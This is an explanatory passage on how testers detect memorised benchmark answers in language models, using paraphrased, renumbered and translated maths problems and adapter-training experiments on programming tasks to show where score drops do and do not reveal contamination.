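A tester can learn more by changing the same problem in several ways. In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a panel of such variants from 100 competition problems, 40 from AMC 2023 and 30 each from AIME 2025 and AIME 2026. Each problem appears verbatim, in three paraphrases, in three versions with rearranged numbers and a new answer, and in translations into Chinese, Spanish, Swahili, Urdu and Arabic. The table shows the running example in these four forms.

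| Form | Question | Answer | Recall that could still help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Smallest integer above 1 relatively prime to the product of the first 20 positive integers | 23 | Text, answer or method |
| Paraphrased | Smallest integer above 1 that shares no prime factor with the product of the integers from 1 to 20 | 23 | Answer or method |
| Renumbered | As in the verbatim form, with 30 in place of 20 | 31 | Method |
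| Translated | The verbatim question in Spanish | 23 | Answer or method |

If a model does well on the verbatim and paraphrased forms but poorly on the renumbered one, it may be recalling answers. If it does well only on the verbatim form, its success may depend on the original wording. Both conclusions still need the other controls, because renumbering can make the algebra harder and a paraphrase can be unclear.

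A low score on translated problems may only reflect a model's weakness in the language. Versions of Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B from different stages of training all did worse in a group of weaker languages, including Swahili and Urdu, than in a stronger group that included Chinese and Spanish. Swahili scores stayed far behind even after further training.

The models made 48 attempts at each verbatim problem and 16 at each variant, for a total of 224 attempts per source problem. Li and colleagues mainly report the share of source problems with at least one correct attempt. For Qwen3-8B on the AIME problems, this share rose from 55% for the base model to 83% after the team's own training, and it was 90% for the version that Alibaba released. This measure suits their aim of testing whether training lets a model solve new problems. It is less useful for detecting memory, because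 a problem counts as solved if one verbatim attempt is correct, even if every attempt at the variants fails. A tester looking for memory should report results for the four forms separately.

They also measured how often a model that solved at least one paraphrase of a problem failed on another, allowing 16 attempts at each. This happened for 40% of such problems with the base version of Qwen3-8B and 3% with the released version. The improvement looks like growing independence from wording, but a higher success rate alone would produce it. A model with a 5% chance on every attempt, whatever the wording, solves a given paraphrase at least once with probability

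1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56.

It will then fail on at least one of the three paraphrases for about 81% of the problems where it solves at least one. As a control, a tester can split the 48 verbatim attempts into three groups of 16 and calculate the same figure, which shows how much inconsistency arises when the wording does not change.

The panel also contains unseen problems, since AIME 2026 took place after the release of the Qwen3 models. A difference-in-differences estimate could compare the score drops on those 30 problems with the drops on AMC 2023, which the team considers potentially contaminated. The estimate would be imprecise with so few problems, and AMC problems are easier, but it would be better evidence about memory than either drop alone.

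### Memory without a drop

Memorization contributes to a score drop only to the extent that the variant disrupts recall. If the model recalls an answer equally well from both versions, as it may after decoding an encoded problem, memory can inflate both scores equally without causing a drop.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured this directly with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task came with a unique code and four possible values for a missing part of the program. Only a private record showed which value belonged to which code, so a model without that record could only guess. For each model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights), each on the records for half of the tasks. The table shows how many points higher a model scored on tasks whose records it had trained on.

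| Model and language | Exact task | Paraphrase | Changed structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |
| Average | 6.33 | 6.28 | 4.05 |

On average, exposure raised the score by 6.33 points on the exact tasks and by 6.28 on the paraphrases. Comparing only these two forms would put the effect of memory at 0.05 points. Changing the structure, such as the layout of a database, removed about a third of the benefit on average, but none of it in two of the four cases.

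The tasks make this result more likely, because the model had to remember a link between a code and a value, which paraphrasing should not disturb. Mathematics problems have no such codes, but an unusual set of numbers could serve the same purpose. *LogitTrace* (2025) uses the term "implicit contamination" for effects that persist after rephrasing, translation or changes of structure.

ALIAS gives similar evidence from more natural tasks. Training on a task raised Qwen's accuracy by 7.6 points with the original names and by 4.2 points with new ones, so more than half of the gain remained after renaming.

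Memorisation can also be present without causing a score drop. A variant may happen to be easier than its source, which can offset the loss from memorised answers no longer helping. A strong model may have memorised every answer and also be able to work every one out, so it scores close to 100% on both versions.

A tester also cannot rule out memory just because other detection methods find nothing. Li and colleagues trained three models on just 200 problems, repeated 10 or 20 times to make memorisation as likely as possible. They then looked for signs of it by asking for answers to truncated problems, asking for answers without any reasoning, and measuring the probability the models assigned to the correct answers. The first two methods gave noisy results. The third is usually scored by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen training problem as more likely to have been seen than a randomly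 chosen new one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores were between 0.51 and 0.65, and DeepSeek-Math already scored about 0.65 before the extra training.

Removing information that a solver needs can sometimes reveal memory more directly. Khouja and colleagues deleted the example phrases from their linguistics problems, so nobody could work out the rules. GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, compared with 2% of the respelled ones. Some of these were lucky guesses, particularly on yes-or-no questions. But GPT-4o once correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh, which it could only have done from prior knowledge of the language.
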